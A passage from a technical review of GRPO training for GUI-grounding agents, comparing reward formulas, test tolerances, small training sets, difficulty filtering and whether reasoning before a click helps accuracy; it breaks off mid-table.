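Some agents choose from a list of the elements on the screen instead of outputting a position. The list comes from a web page's code or from the accessibility tree, which is the description of the screen that software provides for screen readers. The agent outputs the number or name of one element, and ordinary software finds that element and clicks it. The reward rule gives 1 if the agent's identifier matches the correct one.

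Choosing from a list of elements makes the target easier to hit by chance. A random choice from a list of 40 is right 2.5% of the time, whereas a random click on a ScreenSpot-Pro screen hits the average target 0.07% of the time. This difference matters early in training because GRPO needs at least one success in a group to learn from. But identifiers don't show how far apart elements are (elements 12 and 13 aren't necessarily close together), so a dense reward would need extra information about their positions.

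The two rules can also disagree about the same click. A button and the text label inside it may have separate entries in the list. Choosing the label would press the button but fail the identifier match, while a coordinate on the label would pass because it lies inside the button's box. If the list omits the target, as it may with an unlabelled icon, no choice from the list can be correct. Long lists are also a problem, and Hu and colleagues describe a system, Prune4Web, that writes small programs to remove irrelevant elements from a page's structure before the model chooses.

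*Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of whole actions instead of elements. An existing agent proposes several actions, and a second model learns by supervised training to pick the recorded one by its number. On AndroidControl, this improved the choice of action type by 0.9 to 4.3 points for all four agents tested, but click accuracy fell slightly for two of them. Yu and colleagues note that picking from a list can't improve the coordinates of the actions on it.

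*GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) scores both the coordinate an agent outputs and the explanation that accompanies it. One part of the reward checks whether the explanation names the element the agent acted on. An agent that clicks the wrong icon but names that icon correctly passes this check, so the reward also needs its separate test of the coordinates.

### Adding the parts or multiplying them

Lu and colleagues add three parts, each worth 0 or 1:

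$$R = R_{\text{type}} + R_{\text{click}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

Luo and colleagues add a part for text and put weights on format and accuracy:

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{format}} + \beta\,(R_{\text{type}} + R_{\text{point}} + R_{\text{text}})$$

Yang and colleagues multiply the parts that concern the action, so that one failure cancels the rest:

$$R = 0.1\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.9\,(R_{\text{type}} \times R_{\text{text}} \times R_{\text{point}})$$

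*UI-S1* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.1 for correct format, 0.4 for the correct action type and 0.5 for a full match, and counts each part only if the earlier ones pass. *GUI-Shift* adds a format reward to an accuracy reward that requires the action type and all arguments to match.

Suppose the recorded action is a click and the model samples four outputs. One clicks the right element, one clicks the wrong place, one scrolls, and one doesn't parse. The table gives each output's reward and, after the arrow, its advantage. For simplicity, the *GUI-Shift* row gives format and accuracy a value of 1 each. (*UI-S1* actually normalises a total over several steps, so its row covers the step reward alone.)

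| Rule | Right click | Click in the wrong place | Scroll | Unparseable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum (*UI-R1*) | 3 → +1.34 | 2 → +0.45 | 1 → −0.45 | 0 → −1.34 |
| Each part needs the earlier ones (*UI-S1*) | 1 → +1.52 | 0.5 → +0.25 | 0.1 → −0.76 | 0 → −1.02 |
| Format plus full match (*GUI-Shift*) | 2 → +1.41 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 0 → −1.41 |
| Product (*GUI-Libra*) | 1 → +1.72 | 0.1 → −0.49 | 0.1 → −0.49 | 0 → −0.74 |

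Under the sum, the misplaced click scores above the group's average of 1.5, so the update makes it more likely, even though it would fail on a real screen. The product makes it less likely, partly because format has a low weight. If format counted for half of the total, the misplaced click's advantage would be exactly zero, as in the *GUI-Shift* row.

The summed reward can reinforce a misplaced click. Such a click scores 2, compared with 3 for a hit, 1 for a wrong action type and 0 for an unparseable output. It therefore gets a positive advantage whenever its group has fewer hits than wrong types plus twice the number of unparseable outputs. This should be common early in training, or when high-level instructions leave the action type open, and should become rare as the model improves. Even when a misplaced click is reinforced, a correct click in the same group is reinforced more.

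The sum also gives partial credit, which helps a model that can't yet get the whole action right. If four samples click in the wrong place and four scroll, the sum gives the clicks +1 and the scrolls −1, which teaches the model to click at this step. The product gives all eight the same 0.1, so the model learns nothing from them.

The rules agree when each one gives a group only two reward levels and ranks the samples in the same order. With four hits and four misplaced clicks, for example, every rule in the table gives the hits +1 and the misplaced clicks −1. A model that almost always picks the right action type will mostly produce groups like this, or groups where all samples score the same. The choice between sum and product probably matters little for pure grounding and much more for action prediction with high-level instructions.

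A small format weight also loses its effect in two-level groups. *GUI-C²* keeps the weight low so that format doesn't dominate accuracy, and Yang and colleagues set theirs to 0.1 for a similar reason. But suppose seven samples choose wrong actions in the correct format and the eighth doesn't parse. The seven get a reward of 0.1 and the eighth gets 0. Dividing by the standard deviation turns these into advantages of +0.38 and −2.65, the same as if format were worth 1. The product rule then reinforces seven wrong actions. Leaving format out of the reward, as *MobileForge* does, would give all eight an advantage of zero.

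*GDPO* (2026) criticises a different effect of normalisation. Suppose a reward has two parts and one of two outputs fails both. The advantages are the same whether the other output passes one part, giving totals of 0 and 1, or both, giving totals of 0 and 2. *GDPO* therefore normalises each part separately, adds the results and rescales them across the batch. The misplaced click would still get a positive advantage. With the three parts from *UI-R1*, the separate advantages for the four outputs in the table add up to +3.31, +1.00 (the misplaced click), −1.00 and −3.31 before rescaling.

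Most of the later rewards fix this differently, by making one part conditional on another. In *LPO* (2025), the position counts only if the action type is right. The formula in *GUI-R1* has no such condition, and its template gives every answer a point field, so an output that chooses "type" could still earn credit for a point inside the box.

The condition doesn't help if the position score falls too slowly with distance. *The Next Screenshot Knows* gives half a point each for type, arguments and format, and its position score falls from 1 to 0 over the full diagonal of the screen. With coordinates from 0 to 1,000, a click 100 units from the target loses only 0.035 of a possible 1.5 points. In the group of four, that miss would have an advantage of +0.93, compared with +0.99 for the exact click. *MobileForge* gives no position credit beyond 50 units when the target is a point, so the same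 miss would get credit only for its type.

Published scores don't show which combination is best. On a corrected version of AndroidControl with high-level instructions, Yang and colleagues measured step accuracies of 59.3% for their 7-billion-parameter model and 39.7% for the *GUI-R1* model of the same size. Both models started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but Yang and colleagues used 81,000 steps for supervised fine-tuning and then 40,000 for reinforcement learning, while *GUI-R1* used 3,000 examples. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap, if any, comes from the reward. In an ablation, Lu and colleagues found that rewarding the action type did not always help grounding, and they suspected that a larger choice of actions distracts the model from locating elements.

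### How near is near enough in a test

A test can be more lenient than the reward used in training. Lu and colleagues used bounding boxes to score clicks during training, but AndroidControl's test data doesn't always include them. For testing, they therefore counted a click as correct if its distance from the recorded point was within 14% of the screen size, a convention they took from UI-TARS.

On a phone screen 1,080 pixels wide, a tolerance of 14% of the width is 151 pixels. A circle of that radius covers about 72,000 square pixels, seven times the area of an icon 100 pixels square. If the centres of neighbouring icons are 140 pixels apart, a click in the middle of the wrong icon passes. For wide elements, the test can be stricter than a bounding-box check. A click 240 pixels left of the centre of a full-width list entry opens that entry but fails the test.

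Yu and colleagues score clicks in two ways in one evaluation. Their grounding score counts a click as correct if it is within 14% of the screen width from the target, while their step success rate requires the click to land in the target's box, the text to match and the scroll to go in the right direction. A click on a neighbouring icon can therefore count as good grounding but a failed step.

Papers can also combine the parts differently in their headline numbers. Lu and colleagues report 88.5% on AndroidControl's low-level instructions, the average of 94.3% for action type and 82.6% for clicks under the 14% test. This average ignores text and scroll direction, and a step with the right type but a wrong click still counts toward it. Luo and colleagues count a step as successful only if the type and all its arguments are correct. The labels are another source of disagreement. Yang and colleagues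 found errors in the types or coordinates of roughly 20% of the original AndroidControl data, and tested on 398 samples from their corrected version.

### What click-heavy data does to rare actions

About 60% of the steps in Yang and colleagues' supervised data are clicks, while long presses and selections from a menu are rare. Lu and colleagues' training set is also mostly clicks, with only five scrolls and two text inputs, and they left out waiting and long presses. Their AndroidControl test set has 5,074 clicks among 7,868 steps, so a model that always chose "click" would get 64% of the types right. A model can also have high average step accuracy while completely lacking a skill. Only 343 of the test steps require pressing "back", so a model that never did so could still score 95.6%.

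The reward rule affects how strongly the imbalance in action types encourages clicking. With an additive reward, a model that always clicks earns the type credit on most steps, even when it misses the target. With a multiplicative reward, it must also hit the target to earn anything.

GRPO also has trouble with rare actions because it can only reinforce actions that the model samples. If the model chooses a long press 1% of the time on a screen that calls for one, a group of eight samples contains at least one long press only 8% of the time. In the other 92% of groups, no sample has the right type, so the model learns nothing about long presses from the example. Yang and colleagues argue that rare actions are hard to learn from supervised fine-tuning alone, and give this as a reason to add reinforcement learning. But the arithmetic suggests that reinforcement learning helps only once the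 model already tries the action occasionally. Yang and colleagues also balanced their reinforcement-learning data by position in the task and by platform, but not by action type.

*AndroidControl-Curated* (2025) warns that click-heavy data makes models neglect typing and scrolling, and raises the share of these actions in training. This should work well for actions the model already samples fairly often, because most groups will contain a success to reinforce. If the model almost never tries an action, more examples would mostly add groups with no successes, so supervised training would first have to make the action more likely.

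## How a few hundred examples can be enough, and when they are not

GRPO can only reinforce actions that the model already samples, so rare actions are hard to learn. But if a model already finds the right button on some attempts, training only has to make it do so more often, which may take very few examples. In the most striking case, Lu and colleagues trained a model on 136 examples.

### What 136 examples changed

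Lu and colleagues chose their examples for quality, difficulty and diversity. For quality, they took the clicks from the phone part of ScreenSpot, which has clean target boxes, and the other actions from 1,000 randomly chosen AndroidControl demonstrations. For difficulty, they ran the base model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on the candidates and kept only those it got wrong. For diversity, they picked a mix of action types and of icons and text. This left 101 clicks and 35 other actions, 19 of which open an app.

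Training made eight passes through the set, and the model sampled eight answers per example on each pass, for a total of 8,704 answers. This took about eight hours on eight consumer graphics cards. For comparison, Lu and colleagues also applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to the base model, using all of the roughly 500 phone examples in ScreenSpot. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | Base model | SFT, 500 examples | GRPO, 136 examples |
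| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ScreenSpot, phone icons | 61.1 | 71.2 | 84.7 |
| ScreenSpot, phone text | 90.5 | 95.2 | 95.6 |
| ScreenSpot, web icons | 43.2 | 63.1 | 73.3 |
| ScreenSpot, web text | 60.0 | 78.3 | 85.2 |
| ScreenSpot, desktop icons | 40.0 | 46.4 | 59.3 |
| ScreenSpot, desktop text | 80.9 | 85.0 | 90.2 |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 11.8 | 10.8 | 17.8 |
| AndroidControl, action type | 79.3 | – | 94.3 |
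| AndroidControl, clicks | 72.3 | – | 82.6 |

The phone rows are not a fair test because the training clicks come from the same items. ScreenSpot has 502 phone items, and by these scores the base model misses roughly 120 of them. The 101 training clicks probably include most of those misses. The overall ScreenSpot score, which rose from 65.0% to 83.3%, also counts these items.

Excluding the phone scores doesn't weaken the result, however. The average of the four web and desktop scores rose by 21 points, compared with 14 for the two phone scores. The web and desktop items still share ScreenSpot's style of instructions and boxes, so ScreenSpot-Pro is the more independent test, and the gain there was six points.

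AndroidControl is also partly in-domain, because the 35 other actions came from it. Training on so few examples raised action-type accuracy by 15 points, but much of that gain could come from learning which of the five permitted labels goes with which wording, since the low-level instructions already name the action. Luo and colleagues later tested the same two models with their own prompt and got 62.0% and 79.2% for action type. The gain is about the same, but both scores are at least 15 points lower, so the prompt and test set-up matter as much as the training.

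Lu and colleagues conclude from the SFT column that supervised training loses its effect on unfamiliar screens. That fits the ScreenSpot-Pro row but not the web rows, where SFT gained 18 to 20 points from phone examples alone. The supervised run also looks weak, because it scored 71.2% on phone icons that were in its training data, where a model that had fitted the data would score close to 100%. The two runs also used different examples, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method.

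### From 136 examples to 2,000

A later version of the model, trained on about 2,000 examples, scored 33.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro, almost double the first version's score. It also answers without reasoning first, so the extra data may not account for the whole gain. An ablation by Lu and colleagues helps to separate the two changes. It includes a model labelled "THINK V2", which scored 29.8%. They don't define the label, but it presumably means the original method retrained on the larger set. If so, the extra data added 12.0 points of the 15.7-point gain, and shortening and then dropping the reasoning added the other 3.7.

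On the easier ScreenSpot-v2, by contrast, the change in reasoning helped more than the extra data. More data raised the score by only 0.3 points, from 85.4% to 85.7%, and the change in reasoning raised it by another 3.8 points. So 136 examples were nearly enough for ordinary screens when the model reasoned, but far from enough for professional software.

The models given more data also trained for longer. Each went through its data eight times, which gives about 1,100 groups of samples for the small set and 16,000 for the large one, so the ablation doesn't show whether the model needed new examples or just more updates. In the version that Lu and colleagues published in March 2026, the abstract describes a dataset of 2,000 tasks and no longer mentions the set of 136.

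### Groups that give no signal

Selecting for difficulty matters because GRPO provides no training signal when all the samples in a group succeed or all fail. The most useful examples are therefore those the model gets right about half the time.

The hit rate on each example is what matters, and a model's average accuracy is a poor guide to it. If a model hit every target 60% of the time, fewer than 2% of its groups of eight attempts would be uniform, meaning all hits or all misses. If it always hit the same 60% of targets and always missed the rest, its average would be the same but every group would be uniform.

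Real models are much closer to the second case. In *VISTA*, a training method for grounding models, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that under 5% of groups had both hits and misses. If every example had the same hit rate, that rate would have to be above 99.4% or below 0.6% to produce so few mixed groups. The model evidently writes almost the same coordinates in every sample within a group, which is plausible for such a short answer.

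Luo and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they built their training set. They started with about 14 million grounding and low-level examples and 30,000 high-level ones, and had Qwen2.5-VL-7B answer each ten times. They then dropped every example that the model got right all ten times or never, which left 1% of the low-level examples and 5% of the high-level ones. The final set contained all 1,500 remaining high-level examples and 1,500 of the low-level ones. With unfiltered data, the reward rose more slowly during training and levelled off lower.

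This training set is small, but selecting it took a lot of computation. Selection required ten answers for each of 14 million examples, or 140 million answers, while training made nine passes over 3,000 examples, or only 27,000 groups. Claims of data efficiency are usually based only on the examples used in the final training run.

Some filters are better than others at selecting tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard. Zhao and colleagues accepted tasks with pass rates of up to 75%, which means one to six hits in eight attempts, assuming that they excluded zero. A task with seven hits is as likely to give a mixed group of hits and misses as a task with one, but it will soon become too easy as the model improves, while the task with one hit will become more useful. Zhao and colleagues also raised the difficulty as training went on.

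The filter that Lu and colleagues used is cruder, because it keeps whatever the base model got wrong. That includes examples the model never gets right, which give no signal, and examples with wrong labels, which can be a serious problem. In *UI-Ins*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found flaws in about 23% of the instructions in existing grounding datasets. If a model failed on all of the flawed examples and one in five of the sound ones, about 60% of the examples kept by the filter would be flawed. Lu and colleagues avoided much of this problem by starting from clean data, and in their tests, training on the selected examples worked better than training on either a random selection or the entire dataset.

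With noisy data, difficulty selection needs a second check. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit (2025), in *An Efficient Training Pipeline for Reasoning Graphical User Interface Agents*, started from 4.8 million synthetic examples and kept those that Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed. They then trained a second copy of the model on the examples the first had solved, to judge whether an instruction matches its bounding box, and used it to remove mismatches. Finally, they grouped similar examples, kept a few from each group and checked for ambiguity, which left 12,000. This smaller set also gave better results in supervised fine-tuning, where zero advantages cannot arise, so part of the benefit of careful selection comes from cleaner and more varied data.

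### Making more groups useful

Qiu and colleagues change how a group is formed instead of discarding examples. They cut eight crops from one screenshot, each with 90% of its width and height and containing the whole target, and take one sample per crop. The instruction stays the same, but the correct coordinates move. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, a target in the middle of the screen can end up anywhere between 444 and 556 in each direction. A model that always misses or always hits on the full screenshot may therefore get a different result on some crops. The share of groups with both hits and misses rose from under 5% to about 20%.

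They also add the correct answer, the centre of the target box, as an extra example to imitate, but only if at least one of the model's own samples hit the box. This condition is needed because when every sample misses, the group's standard deviation is zero, and the formula divides the added answer's advantage by a tiny constant, which makes that advantage very large. Without the condition, accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro was 57.8%, lower than the 64.3% from training with no added answer.

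Accuracy improved less than the fourfold rise in mixed groups might suggest. On ScreenSpot-Pro, with Qwen3-VL-8B as the base model, ordinary GRPO scored 63.4%, GRPO with groups of crops 64.3%, and the full method 65.8%. Training on cropped images without comparing crops within a group gave 64.0%. Ordinary GRPO had gained almost nine points over the base model despite its many wasted groups.

A small, well-chosen set can compete with a large one because most examples in the large set have no effect on the model at any given moment. Qiu and colleagues trained on about 120,000 examples, and 5% of that is 6,000 mixed groups per pass through the data, which is similar in size to the filtered sets of 2,000 to 5,000 examples in other studies.

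Too much supervised training before GRPO can also weaken the training signal. Li Chen and colleagues trained their small model on synthetic Windows screens, then started GRPO from either an early checkpoint (100 supervised steps) or a late one (900 steps). The base model averaged 60.9% on three benchmarks of real screenshots. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO, the early start reached 64.3% and the late start 63.1%. With a better supervised stage, in which the model learned from a larger one, the scores were 66.3% and 64.4%. In these last two runs, the late start had more groups with identical rewards, even though the reward was a Gaussian designed to prevent them. Li Chen and colleagues point out that the two starts also differ in other ways, such as how far the model has moved from the base.

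### How large is the advantage over supervised training?

Small-data studies often report that reinforcement learning beats supervised fine-tuning (SFT) by a wide margin. Luo and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the same 3,000 examples with each method. It scored 25.2% on ScreenSpot-Pro with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, and 13.8% with SFT. But they ran GRPO for nine passes over the data and limited SFT to one to avoid overfitting.

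*GuirlVG* describes the opposite result. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 2,000 examples, SFT raised accuracy on ScreenSpot from 72.6% to 82.6%, while a standard version of GRPO reached only 79.2%. That version asked for a box and rewarded an overlap above 0.5. A series of changes then took it past SFT:

| Change, added to those above | ScreenSpot (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Standard version | 79.2 |
| Softer format check | 79.9 |
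| Point output with point-in-box reward | 83.4 |
| KL coefficient lowered from 0.04 to 0.0001 | 85.6 |
| KL penalty scaled by the reward | 87.4 |
| Screen resolution stated in the test prompt | 88.0 |
| 5,200 examples instead of 2,000 | 88.7 |

Scaling the KL penalty by the reward keeps the model closer to its starting point on high-scoring answers, which is meant to stop it from over-committing to them. Only 0.7 points of the 9.5-point gain came from more data, and the algorithm's settings mattered far more.

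Each setting's contribution is uncertain, though. A run with a KL coefficient of 0.000001, which is practically zero, scored 77.5%, while a run with no KL penalty scored 84.7%. These runs should have been almost identical, so the seven-point gap suggests that results can vary a lot by chance. Variation this large isn't inevitable. Li Chen and colleagues repeated their best run with three random seeds, and the scores differed by at most 0.9 points. *GuirlVG* also picked each setting by its score on ScreenSpot itself and didn't tune SFT in the same way, so its final six-point lead over SFT probably overstates the advantage of reinforcement learning.

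The gap is smaller when both methods are compared fairly. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit tried many configurations of each on their 12,000 examples. Their best GRPO model scored 83.9% on ScreenSpot, and their best plain SFT model scored 81.4%. On 500 AndroidControl steps, the GRPO model led by 2.2 points with low-level instructions and 7.8 with high-level ones. Qiu and colleagues, using a much larger set of examples, found a 3.6-point lead on ScreenSpot-Pro. Reinforcement learning seems better for grounding, but by a few points rather than by a factor of two.

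It is also less reliable. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit show reward curves for four GRPO configurations. One was ahead for the first 250 steps but collapsed after about 500, eventually earning no reward for correct clicks. They suspect the model had come to rely on the easy rewards for format and length.

### A new skill or an existing one?

*GUI-Eyes*, which reached 87.8% on ScreenSpot with 3,000 examples, states that reinforcement learning unlocks the base model's underlying capabilities. On this view, small training sets work because the model learned to find buttons during pretraining, and GRPO only makes it do so more consistently.

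For part of the data, Luo and colleagues kept only examples that the 7-billion-parameter base model had solved at least once in ten attempts, so training on these could do little more than make existing successes more frequent. Their results on low-level tasks fit this view. GRPO raised the 3-billion-parameter model's average score from 55.7% to 80.9%, mostly by improving its choice of action type. That is about where the 7-billion-parameter model started, and GRPO raised the larger model's score only from 79.1% to 83.3%.

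Pretraining also weakens the popular comparison with older models. Luo and colleagues report better results than OS-Atlas, a grounding model, with 0.02% of its data. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with no further training, averages 17.3% over the categories of ScreenSpot-Pro, already above the 16.6% listed in the same table for the 7-billion-parameter version of OS-Atlas. As *GuirlVG* notes, newer base models have already seen software screenshots in pretraining, and the comparison leaves that data out.

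A harder test is whether training helps with tasks the base model can hardly do. ScreenSpot-Pro separates text targets, which a model can find by reading, from icons, which it has to recognise. The table shows published scores averaged over the benchmark's six software categories.

| Model | Text (%) | Icons (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 29.1 | 5.6 |
| *GuirlVG*, 2,000 examples | 44.1 | 13.2 |
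| *GuirlVG*, 5,200 examples | 51.4 | 14.1 |
| Tang and colleagues, about 100,000 examples | 65.1 | 20.6 |
| Zhao and colleagues, large-scale SFT, then GRPO | 71.8 | 43.5 |

The first 2,000 examples more than doubled accuracy on icons, but the next 3,200 added only 0.9 points, compared with 7.3 for text. Even with 100,000 examples, icon accuracy was only about 21%. This is roughly what we would expect if reinforcement learning mainly helps the model use what it can already recognise. Zhao and colleagues' model scored much higher after large-scale supervised training, which can directly teach a model what unfamiliar icons look like and do.

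Another possible explanation is that *GuirlVG* kept the part of the model that processes images fixed during training, while Zhao and colleagues trained it too and credit this with a substantial improvement. They also used a different base model and higher image resolutions. Perhaps reinforcement learning could teach the model more icons if it also updated the part that processes images.

Reinforcement learning alone would be almost hopeless for a model with little grounding ability. If a model clicked at random on screens like those of ScreenSpot-Pro, only about six of the roughly 1,100 groups in the 136-example experiment would contain a click on the target. Zhao and colleagues started with a model that had little grounding ability, and they used supervised training before reinforcement learning.

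Other developers have reached the same conclusion about examples that are too hard. *GroundGUI* (2026) presents a model trained on 633,000 descriptions of screen elements. The model learns first by self-distillation, which gives a training signal for every token even if all its clicks would miss, and then by reinforcement learning. *IGG* (2026), a benchmark of tasks whose targets may be hidden at first, uses supervised fine-tuning to introduce the rare actions that reveal the targets, then GRPO to improve how the model performs those actions. Its training data had only 55 examples of dragging, so the developers repeated them to make 220.

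Later projects have mostly used larger training sets, probably because more examples tend to raise accuracy. Among models that started from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro was 17.8% with 136 examples, 33.5% with 2,000 and 37.1% with the 17,000 that Zhou and colleagues used. Among models that started from the 7-billion-parameter version, it was 36.1% with 5,200 examples and 47.5% with the 100,000 that Tang and colleagues used. The rewards and other settings differ too, but larger sets clearly still help, though each added example helps less. A better base model can raise accuracy more than any of these changes. Qiu and colleagues measured 52.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B before they trained it, already higher than all of the models above, and 65.8% afterwards.

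Small training sets have helped less with high-level instructions. Luo and colleagues compared their 3-billion-parameter model with the 136-example model on AndroidControl's high-level steps. The base model got 38.9% of steps right, the 136-example model 45.4%, and their own model, trained on 3,000 examples of which half were high-level, 46.6%. The extra data helped more on GUI-Odyssey, a set of phone tasks that span several apps, where the scores were 26.7%, 32.5% and 41.3% in the same order. Yang and colleagues later used 40,000 steps for reinforcement learning alone. Choosing the next step towards a goal depends on how apps work and on what the user has already done, and a few hundred screens can cover very little of that.

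## Whether reasoning before the click helps

Reasoning seems useful for choosing the next step towards a goal, but most early models in this field also had to reason in writing when the instruction was simply to click a named button. Their developers copied the format reward from DeepSeek-R1's training on problems such as mathematics, which was given only if written reasoning came before the answer. Lu and colleagues had some evidence for keeping this rule, since Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored about 6% better on ScreenSpot when it reasoned first, before they trained it. But they later trained a version that answers directly, and it was more accurate.

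### Shortening the reasoning, then removing it

The later version, UI-R1-E-3B (E for "efficient"), went through two training stages of four passes each. The first stage adds a reward for length, using a method called DAST. It gives each example a budget of tokens:

$$L_{\text{budget}} = p\,\bar{L} + (1 - p)\,L_{\max}$$

Here $p$ is the share of sampled answers that are correct, $\bar{L}$ is the average length of the correct ones and $L_{\max}$ is the longest output allowed. If correct answers average 100 tokens and the limit is 1,000, the budget is 325 tokens when six of eight samples are correct and 775 when only two are. The reward for a correct answer rises by 0.5 if it uses exactly the budget and by 0.75 if it uses half. The reward for a wrong answer falls by 0.1 if it uses the whole budget and by 0.55 if it uses half. The model therefore learns to be brief on examples it usually gets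 right and to reason for longer on the others.

The length reward also gives samples different scores when all of them miss. The longest sample then gets the highest advantage, although its click may be no closer to the target than the others.

The second stage drops the reasoning block and trains the model to output its answer directly. The finished model scored 89.5% on ScreenSpot-v2, compared with 85.4% for the original model with reasoning. Its larger training set seems to explain only 0.3 points of the gain. The table compares training methods, apparently all on the larger set.

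| Training, eight passes in total | ScreenSpot-v2 (%) | ScreenSpot-Pro (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full reasoning | 85.7 | 29.8 |
| No reasoning | 86.4 | 32.1 |
| Length reward | 87.3 | 30.8 |
| No reasoning, then length reward | 87.7 | 31.6 |
| Length reward, then no reasoning | 89.5 | 33.5 |

Training without reasoning from the start gained only 0.7 points on ScreenSpot-v2 and 2.3 on ScreenSpot-Pro. The best model, which reasoned only for the first half of its training, beat the model that never reasoned by 3.1 and 1.4 points. Lu and colleagues conclude that reasoning is not essential for simple tasks such as grounding. That seems right for the finished model, but reasoning may still have helped during training. Gaps of a point or two could also be due to chance.

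### Do long answers cause misses?

Zhou and colleagues studied InfiGUI-R1-3B, another early agent trained by reinforcement learning to reason before acting. Its accuracy on ScreenSpot fell as its reasoning got longer, especially when the target was text. Accuracy rose with the number of image tokens, the units in which the model receives the screenshot. They grouped test items with similar numbers of image tokens and split each group by the share of text among all tokens. Accuracy was lower in the half with the higher share of text. They therefore chose a prompt for their own model that asks for the box directly.

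Yang and colleagues found the same pattern with longer reasoning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL models on reasoning written by GPT-4.1, which averaged 210 tokens per step, compared with fewer than 100 in earlier open datasets. They sampled answers to ScreenSpot-v2 and sorted them by length into bins of 30 tokens. Longer answers were less accurate both before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also produced many answers of more than 250 tokens, which were particularly inaccurate.

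These measurements don't show that length causes misses, because a hard item can lead to both a long answer and a wrong click. Lu and colleagues interpret a similar decline in their results this way, and they used long reasoning as a sign of difficulty when choosing training examples. *Thinking in Structures* (2026), which tests spatial reasoning about structures, also concludes that extra tokens often signal uncertainty, although having a model think more slightly raised its overall accuracy in those tests. The split by text share has the same problem. When the number of image tokens is nearly fixed, that share depends almost entirely on text length, so the second test largely repeats the first.

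GRPO can also create the correlation during training. The version that Zhou and colleagues examine divides each answer's contribution by its length. If a miss has an advantage of −0.58, each token gets −0.0116 in a 50-token answer but only −0.0029 in a 200-token one. Long misses are therefore discouraged less per token than short ones, and short hits are encouraged more than long ones. During training, wrong answers grew longer and correct ones shorter. Dividing by a constant instead raised average accuracy on ScreenSpot from 82.3% to 83.2%.

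Better evidence comes from comparing answers with and without reasoning from the same model on the same test items. Yang and colleagues trained models on a mixture of both kinds of answer, so that a prompt could ask for either. On ScreenSpot-v2, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 79.4% when it answered directly and 73.8% when it reasoned first. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 85.6% and 81.4%, respectively. Item difficulty was the same in both modes, so reasoning made the clicks less accurate at this stage of training.

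### Giving the coordinates more weight

One possible cause is that reasoning tokens dominate the loss in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Ordinary SFT weights every token equally. If a recorded answer has 210 tokens of reasoning, 50 for the action and 10 for the coordinates, the coordinates get about 4% of the weight, even though they determine where the click lands.

Yang and colleagues address this with action-aware SFT, which makes two changes. First, each training step appears twice, once with reasoning and once without. Second, the loss gives extra weight to the tokens that determine the action:

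$$L = -\frac{\log p(c) + \alpha_a \log p(a) + \alpha_g \log p(g)}{|c| + \alpha_a |a| + \alpha_g |g|}$$

Here $c$ is the reasoning, $a$ is the action without its coordinates and $g$ is the coordinates. The bars denote the number of tokens, and each probability depends on the screen, the instruction and the tokens already written. The default weights are $\alpha_a = 2$ and $\alpha_g = 4$. In the example above, the coordinates now make up 11% of the weight when the answer includes reasoning and 29% when it doesn't, or 20% on average. Setting both weights to 1 gives the ordinary loss, and with very large weights the reasoning has almost no effect on the loss.

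The table gives accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 in percent as each part is added.

| Training | 3B, reasoning | 3B, direct | 7B, reasoning | 7B, direct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT with reasoning | 73.4 | – | 79.0 | – |
| Direct answers added | 73.8 | 79.4 | 81.4 | 85.6 |
| Token weights added | 76.2 | 81.0 | 83.4 | 86.8 |
| GRPO added | 83.4 | 83.2 | 89.3 | 88.5 |

The token weights helped both with and without reasoning, so the gap between the two modes narrowed by only 0.8 points at each size. Too little weight on the coordinates may explain why SFT weakened grounding in general, but it does not explain well why the same model clicks worse when it reasons.

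Another possible cause, proposed by Zhou and colleagues, is that added text draws the model away from the image, which grounding depends on. If a screenshot takes 3,000 tokens and the instruction 30, adding 200 tokens of reasoning raises the share of text from 1% to about 7%, which seems too small a change for dilution alone to explain the effect. The content of the reasoning may matter more than its length. Zhang, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Help Mobile GUI Agent?*, read the reasoning of commercial models and found that it sometimes contained misreadings of screen details and that the final answer sometimes contradicted it.

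### How reinforcement learning closed the gap

The GRPO stage removed the gap at 3 billion parameters. The model then scored 83.4% with reasoning and 83.2% without, a difference of two or three of the 1,269 test items. Yang and colleagues achieved this using only steps from longer tasks, with no separate grounding examples. The model's reasoning did not get shorter, as its answers averaged 200 tokens before this stage and 206 after it, so long answers don't have to harm grounding.

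A likely explanation is that SFT teaches the model to imitate GPT-4.1's reasoning whether or not a small model can click accurately after writing it, while GRPO makes reasoning less likely if it tends to end in a missed click. The 7-billion-parameter result is a less clean comparison because that model may often have reasoned even when asked to answer directly. Its direct answers still averaged 124 tokens, up from 76 before GRPO.

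*GUI-Perturbed* (2026) tests the opposite case, a model that GRPO had trained to output coordinates directly. It scored 65.8% on relational instructions, against 45.0% and 35.0% for the other two models tested. These instructions identify a target by its position relative to something else. Asking the model to reason made it worse in every condition, though reasoning helped the other two with relational instructions. It is unclear whether the reinforcement learning or the coordinate-only output caused the decline. Hu and colleagues also cite two experiments in which reasoning lowered coordinate accuracy, one by Tang and colleagues.

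A model may click most accurately in the mode it used during reinforcement learning, whether with or without reasoning. In UI-R1's ablation, each model had trained in its own mode, and the difference between full reasoning and no reasoning on ScreenSpot-v2 was small, which fits this view. The larger difference on ScreenSpot-Pro suggests that reasoning may still reduce accuracy when targets are tiny.

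### Reasoning matters more on whole tasks

Removing reasoning lowered performance much more when the agent had to finish a task. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of their 3-billion-parameter model after GRPO. The first three columns give step accuracy on their corrected versions of the datasets, and the last gives task success, all in percent.

| Use of reasoning | Multimodal-Mind2Web | AndroidControl, high-level | AndroidControl, low-level | AndroidWorld tasks |
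| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
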